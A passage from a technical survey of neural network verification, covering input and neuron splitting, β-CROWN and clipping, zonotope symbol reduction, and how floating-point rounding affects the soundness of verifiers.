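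The property y ≤ 2 is true, but splitting the input can't prove it with these lines, however many times we split. Some box always contains the corner (1, 1), where x₁ − x₂ = 0. If the box has sides of length h, the second pre-activation ranges over [−h, h]. The chord then allows the second ReLU an output of h/2 at the corner, which gives an upper bound of 2 + h/2. This is the cluster effect at a margin of exactly zero, and it affects every method that relaxes each neuron with the triangle or with lines around it.

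### Fixing the neurons instead

Neuron splitting divides the problem into two cases at the ReLU's kink at 0. One case assumes that a pre-activation z ≥ 0 and replaces the ReLU with z, and the other assumes z ≤ 0 and replaces it with 0. Lemesle and colleagues trace the idea to Reluplex and note that every leading verifier now uses it. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear in each case. Unlike input splitting, the method can therefore settle any property of a ReLU network, given unlimited time.

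The example network has four cases. The table first shows the results when x₁ and x₂ range over the whole box, and then the results when the sign assumptions are enforced.

| Signs of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | Output | Range, inputs left free | Range, signs enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 2x₁ | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Positive, negative | x₁ + x₂ | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Negative, positive | x₁ − x₂ | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |
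| Both negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The free version proves y ≤ 2, which input splitting could not do, but the union of its cases, [−2, 2], also contains negative outputs. These come from inputs that violate the sign conditions of their own case. For example, the output 2x₁ = −2 requires x₁ = −1, where neither pre-activation is positive. A verifier must keep the sign conditions to get the exact range [0, 2], and an ordinary zonotope cannot store them.

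### Representations that can store a cut

The pre-activations fill a square with vertices (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Cutting it at x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 leaves the triangle with vertices (0, 2), (0, −2) and (2, 0), which is not a zonotope because every zonotope is symmetric about its center. We can complete the triangle to a parallelogram in three ways, using a different side as the diagonal each time. Each parallelogram has twice the triangle's area and none contains another, which illustrates why Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot found no best enclosing zonotope for an intersection.

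The same 2010 paper addresses this by leaving the affine forms unchanged and recording the condition in a second abstract domain for the noise symbols. It calls the result a constrained affine set. How well this works depends on the second domain. In the case with two positive signs, the conditions are ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ 0 and ε₁ − ε₂ ≥ 0. If the second domain stores only an interval for each symbol, neither condition alone narrows either interval, because each symbol can still take any value from −1 to 1 for some value of the other. Octagons, which store inequalities of the form ±εᵢ ± εⱼ ≤ d, represent both conditions exactly. Adding the two conditions gives ε₁ ≥ 0, so the output 2ε₁ has the exact range [0, 2].

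Constrained zonotopes, which Scott and colleagues introduced in 2016 for state estimation and fault detection, allow any linear constraints on the noise symbols. They can represent every bounded convex polytope, and affine layers are as simple to handle as before because they leave the constraints unchanged. Finding a neuron's range is harder because it is now a linear program. PyRAT avoids the solver by using the multipliers described earlier. To split a neuron, it adds one constraint on the neuron's input and replaces the output with that input or with 0.

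Hybrid zonotopes store all cases in one object, with a two-valued noise symbol for each unstable ReLU. Two such symbols cover the four cases of the example network. Lemesle and colleagues point out that one exact representation of a network can be reused for many input sets. But to compute an output bound from it, a verifier must solve a mixed-integer linear program, which is NP-hard in general, and solvers typically use branch and bound to do so. The representation thus only postpones the splitting, and PyRAT can use it only for small networks.

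β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, enforces the sign conditions without storing a set at all. Suppose we want the minimum of a linear bound a·x + c over a box with center x̂ and radii r, under the condition g·x + d ≤ 0. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, the term β(g·x + d) is at most zero on all permitted inputs, so adding it cannot raise the bound above the true minimum. The result is

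(a + βg)·x̂ − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βgⱼ| rⱼ + c + βd.

This is PyRAT's formula, written for inputs instead of noise symbols. When the first sign is positive and the second is negative, the output is x₁ + x₂ and the first condition is −(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 0. The formula gives a lower bound of −2|1 − β|, which rises from −2 at β = 0 to 0 at β = 1. β-CROWN adds one such term for each split neuron during back-substitution, and tunes the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines together by gradient ascent. This requires little more computation than the bound without splits.

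The main difficulty is still the exponential number of cases, and each neuron that a tighter bound makes stable halves the maximum number. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Clip-and-Verify* that implementations of β-CROWN rarely exploit this. The implementations usually compute the hidden neurons' bounds once, at the start, and then tighten only the output bound, because recomputing thousands of hidden bounds for every case would take too long.

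### Discarding the part of the box that is already proved

A linear bound that fails on the whole box may still succeed on most of it. Suppose we want to prove y ≤ 2.5 for the example network. On the full box, the upper lines give y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y can exceed 2.5 only where x₁ > 0.5. We can discard the other three quarters of the box and repeat the analysis for x₁ in [0.5, 1]. The upper bound there is 2.4, which completes the proof after two passes. If we instead keep halving the range of x₁, the proof takes five passes: one for the full box, one for each half, and one for each half of the right half.

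Zhou and colleagues call this clipping. If a violation requires a·x + c ≤ 0, they solve the inequality for one input at a time, with the other inputs at the ends of their ranges that make a violation easiest. For aᵢ > 0 this gives

xᵢ ≤ (−c − Σ_{j≠i} (aⱼx̂ⱼ − |aⱼ|rⱼ)) / aᵢ,

and for aᵢ < 0 the same expression is a lower bound. The new box is the smallest one that contains all inputs satisfying the inequality, and computing it takes a number of operations proportional to the number of inputs.

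Interval analysts used a similar step more than twenty years earlier. Neumaier uses a linear enclosure to locate the minimizer of a function. Let bᵢ be the slope in xᵢ, and let δ be the total width of the error band around the linear part. If bᵢ is positive, the minimizer lies within δ/bᵢ of the lower end of xᵢ's range. From any point farther away, moving xᵢ to its lower end reduces the linear part by more than δ, so the function also decreases. The program then computes a new enclosure on the reduced box and repeats. Neumaier presents this as a generalization of a method from Makino's thesis on Taylor models.

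Neumaier's rule follows from the clipping formula if the threshold is the upper bound v on the minimum given by the upper side of the enclosure. Clipping the box to keep the points where the lower side is at most v gives the distance δ/bᵢ. The two methods therefore differ only in the threshold, which an optimizer has to take from its own bounds and a verifier takes from the property.

A threshold from the property can remove much more of the box than Neumaier's rule does. On the full box of the example network, the linear part of DeepZ's form rises by 2 across the range of x₁ and the error band is also 2 wide, so Neumaier's rule removes nothing. Clipping with the property y ≤ 2.5 removed three quarters of the box. But for y ≤ 2, clipping leaves [0, 1], then [0.5, 1], then [0.75, 1], and never finishes. Neither *Clip-and-Verify* nor the zonotope paper discussed next cites Neumaier or Makino.

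Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, derive a similar refinement from noise symbols. They describe a zonotope as the shadow of a hypercube whose coordinates are the noise symbols. The input and output zonotopes are shadows of the same hypercube, so a condition on the output is also a condition on the input. For y > 2.5, the DeepZ form gives

1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄ > 2.5.

The error symbols ε₃ and ε₄ can contribute at most 1, which leaves ε₁ > 0.5, the same region as before. In general, their method sets all error symbols to the values that most favor a violation and keeps the resulting inequality for the input symbols. It can store this inequality in a constrained zonotope, so the cut doesn't have to be parallel to the axes.

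This works only because the fundamental invariant connects each output to the input that produced it. With AI2's join, which broke that connection in the example network, the same transfer would be unsound. After refinement, the output zonotope is guaranteed to enclose only the outputs of inputs that could still violate the property, which is enough to prove the property but not to report the network's range.

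The connection also helps to find counterexamples. Koller and colleagues set the noise symbols to the values that push the output furthest into the unsafe region, read off the corresponding input, and run the network on it. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, this method found 647 counterexamples within 50 iterations, compared with 257 for a standard gradient attack.

Neuron splits produce conditions that a verifier can use in the same way. If one case assumes z ≥ 0 and the upper linear bound on z is A·x + c, every input in that case must satisfy A·x + c ≥ 0. Relaxed clipping, one of two ways Zhou and colleagues use such conditions, shrinks the input box and then evaluates the stored linear bounds of all hidden neurons on the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, relaxed clipping took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with up to 10 seconds for propagating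 the bounds again.

Complete clipping computes a neuron's bound directly under the conditions, using the multiplier formula above, without changing the box. The bound is piecewise linear in β, and its pieces meet where some aⱼ + βgⱼ is zero. With a single condition, the program can therefore find the best β exactly by sorting these points. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds. The average error of complete clipping was slightly larger, at 0.00085 compared with 0.0007 for Gurobi.

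Both versions can miss what follows from two conditions together. In the case with two positive signs, relaxed clipping removes nothing, for the same reason that intervals on the noise symbols did not help. The multiplier formula for the minimum of 2x₁ gives

−|2 − β₁ − β₂| − |β₁ − β₂|,

which is −2 at the start and 0 at β₁ = β₂ = 1. But changing either multiplier alone never improves on −2, so adjusting them one at a time gets stuck. Gradient ascent from zero raises both at once and reaches the exact bound.

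### Input splitting on small control networks

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network once gives 32 boxes, while halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel image would give 2⁷⁸⁴. The ACAS Xu properties also cover large input regions. For example, one property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever another aircraft is distant and much slower.

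Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of adding clipping to input splitting in α,β-CROWN. Besides ACAS Xu, the table includes a benchmark of stable neural controllers and one of networks for computer systems such as databases. It gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties verified. "Relaxed" here means splitting a box and then clipping each half.

| | ACAS Xu | Stable controllers | Computer systems |
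|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 7.15 million, 281 s | 142 million, 115 s | 4.44 million, 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 2.56 million, 150 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping | 1.53 million, 169 s | 5.33 million, 84 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping needed the fewest subproblems on all three benchmarks, but on two of them the extra work for each subproblem outweighed the benefit of having fewer. The subproblem counts are more reliable for comparison than the times, because the times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition. The number of properties verified rose from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on the other two benchmarks.

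The benefit was clearer on harder problems. One task was to prove that the controller for a simulated quadrotor moving in a plane is stable over a large region of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. On a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

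In the experiments of Koller and colleagues, the zonotope refinement similarly reduced the average number of subproblems on ACAS Xu from 1,611 to 652 and the longest verification time from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, although individual iterations took longer. Their tool, CORA, settled 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu properties with or without the refinement. On the sentence classifiers, the refinement raised the share of settled properties from 80.8% to 89.2%.

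Verifiers now have little room to improve on the ACAS Xu benchmark. In the 2024 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 186 properties, and four other tools with quite different bounds settled between 96% and 99.5%. Splitting compensates for loose bounds when there are only five inputs, so these results are weak evidence of which bounds are tightest.

### Neuron splitting on image networks

On image networks, one neuron split restricts many pixels at once. The gain can be large, as the earlier MNIST comparison of β-CROWN with CROWN showed. The table shows how many properties Zhou and colleagues verified on four competition benchmarks with and without clipping. BICCOS extends β-CROWN with cutting planes, additional linear inequalities derived from cases it has already ruled out. The last column gives an upper limit on how many properties could be verified.

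| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping | BICCOS | With clipping | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL (CIFAR-10) | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, residual networks | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

All four versions ran on the same hardware, which makes this test fairer than most in this field. Clipping helped on every benchmark, with or without cutting planes, and on CIFAR-100 it helped more than the cutting planes did. For comparison, PyRAT verified 68 properties on CIFAR-100 and 49 on TinyImageNet in the 2024 competition. On a small vision transformer, which also contains softmax, clipping raised the share of verified properties only from 59% to 61%, but it halved the average time.

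A verifier must also choose which neuron to split. PyRAT estimates how much splitting a neuron would reduce its approximation error, and weights this by the coefficient of the neuron's error symbol in the output. CORA computes how each candidate split changes the size of the output zonotope, and can split inputs and neurons in the same run. Both rules only estimate the effect on the current bounds. Lemesle and colleagues note that PyRAT's estimate ignores how splitting one neuron may stabilize others.

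Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools in the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN, which had newly added clipping, won. NeuralSAT came second. It combines bounds with the clause learning of logic solvers to avoid repeating failed combinations of neuron signs. PyRAT came third. CORA came fourth although it entered only nine benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered all 25. NNV and nnenum, which propagate star sets, came fifth and sixth. Their lower ranks are consistent with the heavy computation that constrained sets require, but nnenum also ran without a graphics processor and skipped about half of the benchmarks.

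α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when Agate, which combined input splitting with plain intervals, came last. Even without its bug, a first-order method like Agate's would have needed far more boxes on image-sized inputs than any time limit allows.

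## Limiting the number of noise symbols

Branch and bound can repeat the bounding pass millions of times, so each pass should be fast and use little memory. For a zonotope, both time and memory depend on the number of noise symbols. Numerical analysts have merged symbols since the 1990s to limit the time and memory that long computations need, and network verifiers can do the same. But merging removes some of the correlations that make affine arithmetic tighter than interval arithmetic.

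### How the coefficient matrix grows

Each uncertain input and each unstable neuron adds a column to a zonotope's coefficient matrix. With 10,000 neurons, 5,000 symbols and 4 bytes per number, the matrix takes 200 MB. Interval bounds for the same layer take 80 KB.

In a network with L layers of p neurons, the kth layer may have about kp symbols. Multiplying the layer's p × p weight matrix by the coefficient matrix then takes about kp³ multiplications, or roughly L²p³/2 over all layers. If the verifier never kept more than p symbols, the total would be Lp³, which is a tenth as much for 20 layers. Singh and colleagues note that the largest number of symbols determines DeepZ's running time.

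Training with zonotopes needs even more memory because it processes many images at once. The first layer of the six-layer convolutional network that Koller and colleagues trained on MNIST has more than 21,000 neurons. For a batch of 256 images with one symbol per pixel, the coefficients after this layer alone would take at least 17 GB of the 40 GB on their graphics processor, before any ReLU adds a symbol.

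### Folding symbols into a private error

A program can delete a noise symbol without any loss if the symbol has a zero coefficient in every quantity still in use. Rump and Kashiwagi call this garbage collection, but their library INTLAB cannot do it safely, because a Matlab library has no complete list of the variables in use. In a feed-forward network, that list contains only the neurons of the current layer and any earlier ones that a skip connection still needs. On the shifted box of the example network, the output was 6 + 2ε₁, so a verifier could delete ε₂ there.

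To remove symbols that are still in use, a verifier can fold them into a private error term for each neuron. If gᵢⱼ is the coefficient of εⱼ in neuron i, and P is the set of symbols to remove, it replaces their terms with

bᵢηᵢ, where bᵢ = Σ |gᵢⱼ| over all j in P.

The new symbol ηᵢ occurs only in neuron i. Folding is sound because the old terms always sum to a value between −bᵢ and bᵢ. It also leaves every neuron's range unchanged, so any loss of precision appears only when a later layer combines several neurons. The verifier can store all the private errors as one vector, however many symbols it folds.

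With DeepZ's lines, the hidden neurons of the example network were h₁ = 0.5(ε₁ + ε₂) + 0.5 + 0.5ε₃ and h₂ = 0.5(ε₁ − ε₂) + 0.5 + 0.5ε₄. Suppose the next layer computes their sum and their difference:

p = h₁ + h₂ = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄,

q = h₁ − h₂ = ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ − 0.5ε₄.

Adding p and q gives 2h₁ = 1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃, with the range [−2, 4]. If we first fold ε₃ and ε₄, the forms become p = 1 + ε₁ + η₁ and q = ε₂ + η₂, and their sum has the wider range [−3, 5] because ε₄ no longer cancels. Neurify's pair of forward bounds gives the same range because it also keeps only the total error of each neuron.

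An obvious rule is to fold all coefficients below a certain fraction of the largest one, but Rump and Kashiwagi warn that even a very small coefficient may matter later. For example, take two neurons with the forms 21 + 10ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ and 20 + 10ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, and suppose a neuron in the next layer multiplies their difference by 10 and subtracts 9. Its value is always 1. If we fold ε₂, whose coefficient is 1% of the largest, the difference lies in [0.8, 1.2] and the next neuron's value in [−1, 3]. That neuron has become unstable, so its ReLU will add a new symbol.

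Long iterations make this worse. In one of Rump and Kashiwagi's tests, INTLAB iterates the Hénon map, a simple two-variable function known for chaotic behavior. When INTLAB gave each step's rounding errors their own shared symbols, the radii grew slightly and then shrank over 500 steps. When it collected these errors in a private term instead, the radii grew to infinity after 74 steps. In their test with linear equations, the choice made no difference.

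### Which symbols to fold

Several rules for choosing which symbols to fold come from reachability analysis, which bounds the states that a dynamical system can reach. There, the order of a zonotope is its number of symbols divided by its dimension (unrelated to approximation order), and folding is a form of order reduction. Combastel's rule from 2003 folds the columns of the coefficient matrix with the smallest Euclidean length. Girard's rule from 2005 scores each column by the sum of its absolute values minus the largest one, and folds the columns with the lowest scores. A symbol that occurs in only one neuron has a score of zero, and folding it loses nothing because it represents no correlation between neurons.

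The table lists these scores and the plain sum of absolute values for p and q, and shows the effect of folding two symbols.

| Score | ε₁ and ε₂ | ε₃ and ε₄ | Folded first | Range of p + q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length (Combastel) | 1 | 0.71 | ε₃ and ε₄ | [−3, 5] |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 1 | No preference | Depends on the choice |
| Sum minus largest (Girard) | 0 | 0.5 | ε₁ and ε₂ | [−2, 4] |

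Girard's rule loses nothing here, even though it folds the symbols with the largest coefficients. But ε₁ and ε₂ represent the inputs. After folding them, a verifier can no longer identify which part of the input box might violate a property, so it cannot use the refinement methods from the previous section. Folding error symbols makes these methods less effective but keeps them sound.

The new error terms do not have to be parallel to the axes. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, choose an invertible matrix B whose columns are the new directions. If G is the old coefficient matrix, they write each of its columns as a combination of the new directions and add up the absolute values for each direction. The jth new symbol then has the jth column of B as its coefficients, multiplied by the jth entry of

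c = |B⁻¹G|·1,

where 1 is a vector of ones.

If we use the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) for the example, both entries of c are 1.5. The new forms are p = 1 + 1.5η₁ + 1.5η₂ and q = 1.5η₁ − 1.5η₂. Their sum still has the range [−2, 4], but the range of p alone has grown from [−1, 3] to [−2, 4]. The original forms describe an octagon of area 14, and the new ones describe a tilted square of area 18. A box around the octagon has a smaller area, 16, but gives the wider range [−3, 5] for the sum. The best directions therefore depend on what the next layer computes. Müller and colleagues use the principal components of the coefficient matrix, which in earlier experiments gave the tightest results among methods practical in high dimensions.

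Messine's reduced affine forms, introduced in 2002 for global optimization, avoid the choice by keeping only one symbol per input. In the simplest version, each quantity also has one error term of its own, which grows with every nonlinear operation. Another version has separate terms for positive errors, negative errors and errors of unknown sign. This would suit a ReLU, which never falls below its lower line λx. In the example, however, p + q would lie between ε₁ + ε₂ − 1 and ε₁ + ε₂ + 3, which again gives [−3, 5].

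### Reduction in network verifiers

The training system DiffAI, which Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) introduced in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, stores a center, one private error coefficient and m shared coefficients for each neuron. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) calls this representation a hybrid zonotope, but it differs from the hybrid zonotope with two-valued symbols in earlier sections. The idea of combining private errors with shared symbols comes from program analysis, where Goubault and Putot introduced it in *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008).

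A hybrid zonotope is a box if it has no shared symbols and an ordinary zonotope if it has no private errors. Mirman and colleagues let the designer of a network move between the two by inserting layers that affect the analysis but not the network's output. A correlation layer gives each selected private error its own shared symbol, which leaves the set unchanged but lets the errors cancel later. A decorrelation layer keeps the k symbols with the largest sums of absolute coefficients and folds the rest. As the table shows, this score does not always distinguish a symbol that several neurons share from one that occurs only once. The training framework *PaRoT* (2020) offers the same conversions.

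The error from an unstable ReLU at first affects only one neuron, so storing it as a private error loses nothing until the next linear layer. If A is that layer's weight matrix and b the vector of private errors, the verifier can either add a column for each nonzero entry of b, which is exact, or replace b with |A|b, which is interval propagation and requires almost no memory.

Transformers need reduction more than most networks because products also add symbols. Each attention head computes a score for every pair of words, so for a 20-word sentence, four heads produce 1,600 scores per layer, each with its own approximation error. The verifier DeepT therefore applies the decorrelation rule between layers.

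PyRAT can limit the number of symbols for any network. According to Lemesle and colleagues, it merges symbols when their number would exceed a set maximum, and users can tune the reduction for each network. One available criterion comes from an algorithm Kashiwagi presented in 2012. Rump and Kashiwagi note that good strategies of this kind need the coefficients of all variables still in use.

For training in CORA, Koller and colleagues carry approximation errors through the network as intervals and add them to the zonotope only at the end. They also reduce the number of input symbols by using one per adversarial attack instead of one per pixel, and they center the input set on the average attack. This set does not cover every permitted perturbation, so it would be unsound for verification, but training doesn't require soundness. On a small MNIST network, training with the smaller set gave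 94.0% verified images, compared with 93.8% for the full box. On the six-layer network, one pass through the training data took 61 seconds, compared with 20 for interval training and 6 for ordinary training.

### Fixed depth and long iterations

A feed-forward network cannot have more symbols than its inputs and neurons combined. In the earlier cost example, with 784 inputs and 20 unstable neurons among the 200 in each layer, the zonotope at the sixth layer has 884 symbols and an order of about 4. An iteration in the plane that adds two error symbols per step reaches an order of about 1,000 after 1,000 steps. Kühn therefore needed reduction, while many network verifiers can do without it.

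Some networks, such as monotone operator deep equilibrium models (monDEQs), are themselves iterations. A monDEQ applies one layer repeatedly until its state stops changing, then computes its output from this final state. Müller and colleagues verify monDEQs with a tool called Craft, which propagates a set of states until the new set lies inside the previous one. They prove that the new set then contains the final state for every input in the box. Further steps can shrink the set without losing any final states.

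Craft also uses reduction to make it easier to check whether one set contains another, which is co-NP-complete for general zonotopes. It regularly reduces its sets to p shared symbols with an invertible coefficient matrix, plus a separate error term for each neuron. It then rewrites the inner set using the outer set's directions as coordinates and checks that the inner set extends no further than the outer set in any of them. Every containment this check reports is real, though it may miss some. The table shows how the number of operations grows with the number of neurons p and the number of steps L.

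| Representation | Propagation | Containment check |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Lp² | p |
| Zonotope | L²p³ | At least p⁶, even for an approximate check |
| Linear bounds | L²p³ | Intractable |
| Zonotope with regular reduction | Lp³ | p³ for an approximate check |

Craft was about 100 times faster than earlier verifiers for monDEQs, handled networks about ten times larger, and certified 25% more.

### Saving memory without folding

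In convolutional networks, most coefficients in the early layers are zero. A neuron in the first layer of Koller and colleagues' six-layer network depends on 9 of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and neurons in the next three layers depend on 36, 100 and 256. Sparse storage, which keeps only the nonzero coefficients, can therefore save a lot of memory in these layers, but the fully connected layers that follow fill the matrix with nonzero coefficients.

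Another option is to process the symbols in groups. *Scaling-up the Analysis of Neural Networks by Affine Forms* (Soualah, Martel and Abide, 2023) divides an image into blocks and lets only one vary in each pass. With four blocks, the analysis of a fully connected clothing classifier took 5,700 seconds instead of 13,000. For a convolutional one, the analysis took 3,960 seconds with four blocks instead of 5,700, but 4,480 with eight, because the blocks overlap.

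Adding the results of all blocks is provably exact for linear layers but can be unsound with ReLUs. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is zero on [−1, 1]² whenever one of the inputs is fixed at 0. The two passes, which each vary one input, therefore both return zero. Their sum is also zero, although the true range is [0, 1]. On a ReLU network, each pass thus proves robustness only against changes within its own block, which is still useful for local disturbances such as a stain on a camera lens.

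Instead of noise symbols, back-substitution stores the two lines for each neuron and a row of coefficients for each bound it is computing. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, one row takes 40 KB. Bounding all 10,000 neurons of the next layer at once would take 400 MB, but the rows are independent, so a verifier can process 100 at a time using only 4 MB. The drawback is that back-substitution has to go back through all earlier layers for each new layer.

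Independent rows also suit graphics processors. GPUPoly, presented in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, runs DeepPoly's back-substitution on a graphics processor and combines it with interval analysis. For networks too large for one processor, the 2026 paper on tensor parallelism and fully sharded data parallelism applies these two techniques to verification. Both divide a network's weights among several processors, which lowers the memory each one needs but does not reduce the total number of coefficients.

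## Accounting for rounding errors

In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, a computer stores each number with only 24 significant bits, so it has to round the results of most additions and multiplications. Ordinary numerical software accepts these errors because they are usually harmless, but a bound is valid only if it covers every deviation from the true value, including rounding errors. Stolfi and de Figueiredo call an algorithm self-validated if it tracks the accuracy of every quantity as part of computing it. Such an algorithm uses the same intervals or noise symbols to cover both rounding errors and uncertainty in the inputs. If rounding makes the result too wide, the program can repeat the computation in higher precision.

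For plain intervals, outward rounding is enough. Affine forms need more care, because their coefficients also record correlations.

### Rounding a shared coefficient

Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits, and a program computes z = x/3 for x = ε₁. Rounding the coefficient of the exact form ε₁/3 away from zero gives 0.34ε₁, whose range contains the true range of z. But the program then computes x − z as 0.66ε₁, which never exceeds 0.66, although the true difference at x = 1 is about 0.667. The bound is wrong because rounding the coefficient changed the correlation between x and z. Rounding toward zero doesn't help, since the range of 0.33ε₁ doesn't contain the true range of z.

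Stolfi and de Figueiredo give the correct rule. The program may round each coefficient either way, but it must add a new noise symbol whose coefficient is at least the sum of the rounding errors in that step. In the example, z becomes 0.33ε₁ + 0.0034ε₂. The difference x − z is then 0.67ε₁ − 0.0034ε₂, which can reach 0.6734. The program can safely round the new coefficient up because no other form contains ε₂ yet.

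INTLAB bounds these errors with interval arithmetic. To add two forms, it computes each new coefficient as a narrow interval, keeps the midpoint, and adds up the radii, rounding upward. It can store the total as a private error of the new quantity or give the total its own noise symbol. In Rump and Kashiwagi's Hénon map test from the previous section, only separate symbols kept the enclosure bounded for 500 steps. Private errors failed after 74 steps and plain intervals after 46. A digital filter also needed separate symbols.

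A feed-forward network has a fixed and usually small number of layers, so private errors are probably adequate for most networks. Using a separate symbol for each neuron's rounding errors would also take a lot of memory. DeepZ adds a symbol only for each unstable neuron, but almost every neuron has rounding errors, so a layer of 200 neurons could add 200 columns to the coefficient matrix even if every neuron were stable.

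### DeepZ's interval coefficients

In DeepZ, Singh and colleagues avoid the extra symbols by making each coefficient an interval, with its lower end rounded down and its upper end rounded up. The slope and offset of an unstable ReLU's line are intervals too. Each exact coefficient lies inside its interval, so the form still includes the correct correlation.

On the full box of the example network, all the coefficients are 1 or 0.5, which a binary computer stores exactly. On the half with x₁ in [0, 1], the slope is 2/3, which it cannot store exactly. In double precision, DeepZ encloses this slope between two neighboring numbers about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The input x₂ enters one hidden neuron with this slope and the other with the negative of this slope, so the coefficient of x₂ in y becomes an interval of ±1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of zero. As with Hansen's interval coefficients, the rounding errors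 add up instead of canceling, but here the intervals are very narrow.

The network itself also rounds when it runs, and the result depends on the order of its additions. With three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. DeepZ adds further error values to its intervals to account for these differences and for different rounding modes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity trace this technique to a 2004 paper by Miné.

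Singh and colleagues remark that Fast-Lin is not sound in floating-point arithmetic. The two verifiers' intervals match except for rounding errors, so the interval Fast-Lin computes on a real computer is not a proof.

### How large the errors are

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses the standard error bound for a sum of n products, such as a neuron's pre-activation. Leaving aside overflow and extremely small numbers, the error is at most

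γₙ · Σ|wᵢxᵢ|, where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation. Each product goes through at most n roundings, and each rounding multiplies it by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. The bound holds for any order of addition.

| Format | u | γₙ for 1,000 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.63 |
| 32-bit (single precision) | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
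| 64-bit (double precision) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |

Suppose the last layer of a single-precision network has 1,000 inputs, and the absolute values of the products of weights and inputs add up to 50 for each of two classes. Rounding can then change each score by up to 0.003, and the margin between them by up to 0.006. This error is too small to matter if a verifier has proved a margin of 0.5, but a proved margin of 0.001 does not cover the network as it actually runs. If the exact margin is at least m on the whole box and rounding changes it by at most E, the computed margin is at least m − E. A verifier could therefore require a margin above E instead of above zero.

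Errors from earlier layers also contribute to E. In Murray's analysis, each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, then adds its own rounding error. The resulting worst-case bound can be far larger than the actual error.

Rounding error grows with the size of the activations, whereas the effect of a perturbation grows with ε, so rounding matters most when the inputs are large compared with the permitted change. Murray tested the same architecture on CIFAR-10 and on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. The Euclidean norm of the largest input in the region was typically about 207 times that of the perturbation on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST. The allowance for rounding was 1.09 times the allowance for the perturbation on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times on EMNIST.

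### Which verifiers account for rounding

Verifiers differ in whether they cover their own rounding errors, those of the network, or neither.

| Verifier | Covers its own rounding? | Covers the network's rounding? |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, NNV, CORA, nnenum, Marabou | No | No |
| PyRAT in its sound mode | Yes | No |
| DeepZ, DeepPoly, GPUPoly | Yes | Yes by design, but disputed for other orders of addition |
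| Murray's certifier | Yes | Yes, for a known number format |

The first row follows Murray's classification and includes the tools that placed first, fourth, fifth and sixth in the 2026 competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point on CPUs and GPUs. Szász and colleagues judge it more favorably, counting its β-CROWN component among the methods that bound the exact output correctly.

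Lemesle and colleagues describe PyRAT's sound mode, which computes floating-point lower and upper bounds on the exact result of every operation. The mode does not run on graphics processors, and users can switch it off for speed. PyRAT competed in 2026 on a machine with a graphics processor, so it probably ran without this mode. Graphics processors do support directed rounding, and GPUPoly uses it throughout.

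A certifier can guard against rounding errors without exact arithmetic. An earlier version of Murray's certifier used exact fractions to bound how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, which took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. The new version computes the same bounds in double precision, tracks the rounding error, and takes 19.5 seconds. The results agree to about ten digits.

### Verified networks that misbehave

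*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), by Jia and Rinard, showed that rounding can invalidate the guarantees of complete verifiers. For some inputs very close to the limit of the network's robustness, the verifier certified that no permitted perturbation would change the classification, but one did when the network was run.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output the deployed network computes. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for interval arithmetic with outward rounding. They also built image classifiers whose behavior depends on the number format or the order of addition. One of them classified 98% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.1%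 in others. In one setup, the only difference was whether the network processed one image at a time or ten.

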